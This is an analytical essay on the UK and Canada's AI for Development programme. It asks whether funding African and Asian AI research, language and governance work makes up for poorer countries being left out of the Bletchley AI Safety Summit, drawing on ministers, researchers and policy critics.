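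IDRC says it wants to advance Southern leadership in global decisions about AI, but the FCDO lists "international interest in southern perspectives" among the programme's assumptions. AI4D helps African researchers produce evidence, but it depends on powerful governments and companies being willing to listen, which the critics of Bletchley doubted.

### Safety and governance work

Policy and governance account for two of the six outputs in the review of AI4D, and for 46% of the weight in the programme's score. The three policy hubs are in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, and each serves its part of the continent. The Senegalese hub, an advocacy firm called Niyel, works with several French-speaking governments on what they stand to gain or lose from AI policy. AI4D also supports the African Union's development agency, which assesses what countries need and brings officials together.

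Most of this work concerns harms that the Bletchley summit left for others to address. IDRC's list of risks includes bias, gender inequality, job losses and government surveillance, but not loss of control over frontier models. AI4D's idea of safety is therefore much closer to that of the summit's critics than to the summit's own.

In December 2024 the FCDO and one of AI4D's grantees, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, helped convene a conference on AI in Africa. Wilton Park's *Successfully harnessing AI in Africa* includes an African AI Safety Summit among its recommendations. Ten months later the UK announced something more modest, an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town.

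The hub is nevertheless the part of AI4D that comes closest to the Bletchley agenda. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* says the hub will train researchers and policymakers to detect harms from AI and build tools for this in several African languages. It also aims to "position African actors in global AI rule-making processes". This aim concerns participation and, unlike the wording at Bletchley, is not tied to the Sustainable Development Goals. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025) describes the hub as the first AI4D lab dedicated to policy and governance. The hub came almost two years after the programme's launch at a safety summit, and neither funder published the hub's budget or said which rule-making bodies it would try to enter.

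At the same event, the FCDO and IDRC launched the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. This £2.75 million scheme, which includes £1 million from the FCDO, funds experiments that test which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. AI4D needed something like this because its first-year figures on beneficiaries were so weak. However, the experiments do not address whether frontier models are safe.

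### From Seoul to New Delhi

AI4D was largely absent from the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first after Bletchley. Before the summit, Chatham House had urged governments to make local capacity central to AI for development. The announcements featured on the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page covered severe risks, a network of safety institutes, companies' safety commitments and a San Francisco office for the UK's institute. AI4D's own timeline has no entry for Seoul either.

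The UK announced the Asian expansion at the G7, three weeks after the Seoul summit. The choice was awkward, because the G7 is one of the closed forums that Adan had criticised. The UK could have announced the money in Seoul, where African ministers took part.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Funders Collaborative pledged $10 million to help African groups make AI work in African languages. A study for IDRC had found that the internet holds over 2,500 times more data in English than in all local African languages combined. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney that covering about 40 languages would take $50 million over four years, so the pledge was a fifth of the donors' own estimate. Uyi Stewart of the non-profit Data.org warned that without trained AI specialists in Africa, large technology companies could become the main users of the new data. The UK backed the pledge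 in the same week it declined to sign the summit's statement.

At the G7 summit it hosted in June 2025, Canada put another CAD1.5 million into computing power for researchers in poorer countries. The G7 leaders also said they intended to expand the Funders Collaborative. The Cape Town announcements followed on 1 October, around meetings of the G20, which South Africa was chairing.

AI4D was most prominent in New Delhi in February 2026, where David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister, presented three projects:

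- UK support for the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which aims to make AI work in 40 African languages
- a computing hub at the University of Cape Town, separate from the safety hub there, which Lammy called Africa's first dedicated public-sector AI cluster
- an Asian observatory on responsible AI, which four organisations will run for three years, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*

The government described all three as part of the £58 million programme, whose total had not changed since Puglia. Lammy was therefore announcing how the UK would spend money that Sunak's government had already promised. The languages project was not entirely new either. At the time of the Paris summit, Masakhane had been in talks with the donors about running such a hub. The UK now hoped to reach 700 million people, as in the Bletchley goals, but in 40 languages instead of 46.

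Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, welcomed the languages project but thought it offered more than access to useful tools. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the session, *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026), he argued that the Global South had never lacked intelligence, only "the power to define how that intelligence is recognized, recorded, or transmitted". He said that models without African languages put largely oral civilisations at risk. He also asked for computing power, talent and research capacity, and called developing talent the first step towards sovereignty. AI4D pays for some of each. But the power Thigo described also depends on the companies that train the most widely used models, and none of the three projects gives African governments any say over those companies.

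### A turn towards science

The UK's next programme had less to do with AI governance. On 20 May 2026 Chapman, then the development minister, announced AI for Development Science Breakthroughs, a separate programme that the FCDO will run with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. She called it a "modest investment" and did not give a figure.

The FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* lists three priorities: weather prediction and hazard warnings, crop engineering, and drug discovery. Private companies have little reason to develop drugs or crops for people who cannot pay much for them, so there is a good case for using aid to develop them. The FCDO promises to follow the responsible AI principles it developed through AI4D, but neither AI safety nor African influence on AI governance is among the new programme's priorities.

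The new priorities fit the direction of British aid better than AI governance does. In July 2026 the FCDO published a new approach to development. Vota reports that it put humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature first and did not mention digital technology as a priority.

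## Whether development funding answers the criticism

No minister appears to have claimed that AI4D made up for the short guest list at Bletchley. In a summary of its talks before the summit, the UK government instead called its approach to engagement "inclusive and comprehensive", which would leave nothing to make up for. Still, it is possible to build a case that the programme answers the critics, mostly from things that officials did say:

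1. A summit on frontier risk may be small, because few countries build frontier AI.
2. What other countries chiefly lack is access to AI's benefits and the capacity to govern AI.
3. AI4D supplies both.
4. So a narrow summit with a development programme beside it treats those countries fairly.

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, openly defended keeping the summit small. The ministers who launched AI4D talked mostly about access, though none said it was what poorer countries lacked most. The FCDO claims progress on both benefits and governance. The conclusion about fairness is inferred from these positions.

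### Who needed to be at Bletchley

Clifford wanted a tightly focused meeting and limited the corporate guests to companies "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). A week after the summit, he explained the hurry to MPs, as recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and said nobody could predict what they would be able to do. A government that believes this has good reason to call a meeting quickly and keep it manageable.

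*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is sympathetic to the Bletchley summit's narrow scope and describes the countries present as coming from every region and income group. Nine of them, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, so the summit was fairly open compared with those forums.

A small group can also start something that others join later. In her essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Adan gives the example of the global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries. But she thinks policymakers underrate the risks of starting small. An early agreement can fix a framing that newcomers will not accept. She thinks it is particularly risky to start with the spread of dangerous technology, because poorer countries may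 suspect that the real aim is to hold back their economies. The frontier risks discussed at Bletchley partly concerned the spread of such technology.

She also questions whether only a few countries matter today. AI tools for designing biological molecules need relatively little computing power, so people in many countries may already be able to build harmful tools. She criticises exclusive forums in general and does not discuss AI4D. She wrote before the summit and thought it might be a partial exception.

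Clifford's evidence to MPs makes the short guest list harder to defend, because it shows the UK had already found a way to combine a small group with a wider one. On the second day, the summit split into two sessions. Sunak chaired one for "like-minded" governments (the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea), where nine AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Donelan chaired the other, for ministers from all 28 countries, which produced the plan for an international scientific report.

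Clifford justified the split mainly by pointing to China, whose AI companies served a separate market and with which Britain had no close security cooperation. But the smaller session also left out Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Since the most sensitive bargaining took place without most of the guests, inviting twenty more governments to the wider session would not have slowed it. The extra governments might have slowed agreement on the Bletchley Declaration, but Clifford conceded that its text was "relatively high-level" even with 28 countries.

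### What poorer countries lack

Plenty of evidence shows that access is a serious problem. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that about 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. ("Global Majority" is a newer term for roughly the same countries as the Global South.) *AI regulation talk*, a Bot Populi essay hostile to both the summits and the technology companies, states that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity and that in some countries a single AI chip costs 60–75% of what the average person produces in a year.

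African governments have also put development first in their own texts. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali that focused more on AI's economic promise than on systemic risk. The African Union's AI strategy does cover risk, but its four categories, as Okolo and Raji list them, do not include loss of control over frontier models. They are environmental damage, faults such as bias and poor data protection, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values.

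At the launch of AI4D, ministers from Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria also stressed access. Bosun Tijani of Nigeria, for example, told the UK government that his duty was to make sure his country could take part in creating value from AI. But all three countries attended the Bletchley summit, so their welcome for the programme is poor evidence that a country without a place there would have accepted money instead of one.

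The main objection is that poorer countries need protection from frontier AI as well as access to it. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that the risks will probably fall hardest on states with the least money to absorb a shock. In 2022, a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica cost about 2.4% of the country's annual output. That attack is evidence of how exposed a small state can be, rather than of what AI adds, but the article warns that AI could make such attacks more frequent and severe. (It also says that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their output in 2021, or $4.12 billion. Both figures cannot be right, because $4.12 billion was well under 1% of the continent's output.)

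Wiaterek and her co-authors also argue that safety helps development. Kenyans adopted the mobile money service M-Pesa partly because they trusted its security. The Philippines spent over $2 billion on a nuclear plant at Bataan that never operated, which the article blames on a failure to consider local risks. Neither case involved AI, and trust was only one reason for M-Pesa's success, but they make it harder to treat safety as a concern for rich countries and access as a concern for poor ones. The article criticises the summits and other governance forums, not AI4D.

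Researchers from the regions concerned disagree about which risks matter. In the Brookings panel discussion *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worried about Southeast Asia's criminal networks using frontier models. Their scam centres already employ hundreds of thousands of people. Users may also get around a model's safeguards more easily in languages its developers have little data on, and poorer governments may be unable to afford defensive AI tools.

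Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, took almost the opposite view, saying that the AI safety movement had failed because it pursued speculative dangers while data centres used up the Pacific's water and power. Yet he too objected that outsiders treated indigenous people as a resource to extract from rather than as colleagues. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa, said that AI safety for the continent had to include a substantial African role in global discussions about it. The panel's complaints were about Western-led AI safety work, and none of these speakers was assessing the UK's aid.

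Access may well be the most urgent need for many governments, but countries that need access also have interests in how companies test and release frontier models. The argument that AI4D answers the criticism leaves those interests out.

### What AI4D can supply

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three ways for countries or companies to share the benefits of AI internationally. They can share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the profits. AI4D mostly shares resources, in the form of training, data and computing power. This suits countries that want to build their own AI instead of relying on foreign systems, but it is slow and does not give anyone cheaper access to the best models.

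AI4D also reaches only some countries. Eleven African countries had AI4D labs, open or planned, including all three that had attended the Bletchley summit. The other 43 of Africa's 54 countries had neither a seat at the summit nor a lab, though AI4D's policy hubs and health networks reach some of them. IDS, a British development research institute, complains that most projects across the AI for development field are concentrated in a few countries that already have digital industries, naming Kenya, South Africa, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda. AI4D has or plans labs in all five, but its network also includes labs in Mali and Burkina Faso that get no British money.

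More funding would not necessarily solve this quickly. The FCDO warns in its review that a large influx of money could overwhelm the relatively few African institutions able to use it. IDRC is therefore considering sending some of the money through bigger intermediaries. That might protect small universities from more work than they can handle, but it would put another organisation between them and the donors.

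Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024), one of the few outside commentaries to mention AI4D by name, credits Britain for pairing safety with benefits and for its wider record in digital development. In the early 2000s, Britain's aid ministry worked with Vodafone on the ideas that became M-Pesa, which by one estimate lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of extreme poverty.

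But the article also warns about public services depending on private companies. In 2020 Rwanda signed a ten-year deal with Babylon, a British digital health firm, to deliver much of its primary care. Three years later Babylon's financial trouble disrupted basic services for many Rwandans. Chatham House wants the UK and other donors to go beyond consulting local organisations and support "digital self-determination", by which it means giving people more control over how technology, data and services are developed and used. It also asks for more attention to the low-paid workers who filter offensive material for AI companies, whose situation the FCDO's review of AI4D does not mention.

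These criticisms are about the UK's digital development strategy and donors' approach in general. The article appeared five weeks after the joint programme with IDRC began, which was too early to judge the programme's work. AI4D would partly meet the standard of self-determination. Its grantees develop their own tools and datasets, and most of the money goes to research grants, but only the FCDO and IDRC sit on the committee that approves the budget.

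Another worry is that AI may be the wrong thing to fund. In the Brookings commentary *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) warns against "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems. At a Kigali summit session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, attendees received a report claiming that AI was the only way to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. Okolo points out that companies making such claims often have products to sell to African governments.

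Okolo does not discuss AI4D, and it would be unfair to judge the programme by that report. Google and the African Leadership University had helped to convene the FCDO's conference on AI in Africa four months earlier, which suggests a shared network but not necessarily shared beliefs. The review makes a milder assumption, that AI has "the potential to solve persistent social and economic challenges". Some of the projects are also modest. In South Africa, for instance, AI4D supports a network of air pollution sensors that cost about $100 each.

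The programme also does fairly well on Okolo's demand that Africans lead the research. It does less to address her warning that AI must not distract governments from basic needs. Okolo accepts that investing in AI could bring better electricity, internet connections and schools, which would remain useful even if enthusiasm for AI faded. AI4D pays for some training and computing power, but not for power stations or national networks.

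### Money in place of a say

Even a much bigger AI4D would not give countries what critics of exclusive governance are asking for. Okolo and Raji say that inclusion should mean a significant role in starting international agreements, rather than just observing or signing a finished text. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), which several of the same researchers worked on, treats a voice in governance and access to the technology as separate needs and recommends action on both. Civil society groups also raised unequal access to resources and weak participation together at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. All three sources are about global governance and do not single out the UK.

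Donors choose what aid to offer and can attach conditions, and the recipient has to accept them or do without. In AI4D, for example, IDRC has to apply a Canadian rule that stops the country's research agencies from funding researchers affiliated with certain organisations on a government list. The FCDO expects that the rule could limit grants in Asia. The rule may be sensible, but the Asian universities it affects had no part in making it.

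Some writers argue that benefit-sharing can make inequality worse. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, fear that it will reinforce the power of the US and China, and could leave poorer countries out of AI governance in the long run. They point to global health, where poorer countries share genetic material with researchers in rich countries but seldom get a fair share of the resulting products. Clare and colleagues also warn that some arrangements could create dependencies that leading AI states then use to influence other governments.

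This danger is greatest when a country relies on foreign systems that the supplier can withdraw. AI4D's grants mostly pay for people, data and labs that stay in the country, and the FCDO's review describes no requirement that recipient governments support British positions on frontier AI. Recipients are more likely to become dependent on the grants themselves, which could end in 2029. General arguments about benefit-sharing therefore justify watching AI4D's terms, but they are not evidence that the programme has increased British power over its recipients.

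One good reply in the UK's defence is that a seat at the summits was never worth much, because their declarations are not binding. *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (Davison, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. A university lab may well do more for a country than a signature on a vague text. But this reply is awkward for the British government, which presented Bletchley as a landmark. Clifford told MPs that the summit's main achievements included the declaration and the scientific report, and if these mattered, being left out of them mattered too.

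The other reply is that funding can give its recipients a say later. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Davison that people with time and resources had dominated technical standard-setting in the past, which tended to exclude experts from the Global South. A delegation without specialists is unlikely to change much, so paying to train them helps countries participate. Adams's own organisation is an example, as IDRC says it co-leads the AI4D safety hub in Cape Town.

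So far, though, AI4D has mostly influenced African policy, and its partners on the UN panel serve as individuals. None of this has given an African government a part in the testing arrangements that the like-minded countries agreed at Bletchley. Training more experts may eventually help, but the governments and companies involved would also have to let them in.

### Ghana's lab and Kenya's seat

Ghana is a good test case because it received a lab through the programme but had no seat at the summit. It also did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, which were among the forums that British officials had left to deal with bias and job losses.

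The small-summit argument does not explain why Kenya was present and Ghana was absent, since neither country builds frontier AI. The UK had evidently decided to invite a few African governments, and it may have had other sensible reasons for leaving Ghana out.

AI4D has been good for Ghana. In its first year, the programme produced six new datasets, three of them from its Responsible AI Lab (RAIL) at the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Kumasi. One of RAIL's datasets contains annotated pictures of diseased crops. Seventeen researchers at the lab were working on devices for disabled people, such as an AI-enabled wheelchair. Another team at the university trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats. The model classified the insects with 92% success and could help to target disease control.

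The lab also has some influence. Its head contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy, and the lab received a grant to help AI4D's labs in all 11 countries work together. One of RAIL's stated aims is to influence AI policy in Ghana and Cape Verde. The UK is only partly responsible for this, because the lab started under IDRC's earlier partnership with Sweden. The UK helped to expand the lab, and a German aid agency contributes too.

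Kenya and Ghana both have AI4D labs, but only Kenya had a seat at Bletchley. Clifford told MPs that every country at the summit could nominate an expert to the scientific report, so that all 28 could "participate in an equal way". Ghana had no such right, although it had people at RAIL who could have served as its expert. AI4D can supply a country with expertise, but not with the right to nominate an expert.

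Senegal is weak evidence that aid leads to influence. It was not at Bletchley, but it signed the Paris statement in February 2025, a month after its ministers attended the launch of two AI4D labs in the country. The labs probably had little to do with the signing, because Senegal was already a member of the Global Partnership on AI in 2023, before AI4D had any British money, and Paris was a far larger summit than Bletchley.

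A place on the scientific report's panel would be a more direct remedy for Ghana. Adding one adviser would cost almost nothing compared with running a lab. The UK is well placed to propose this because it chose the original countries and planned to house the report's secretariat in its science ministry.
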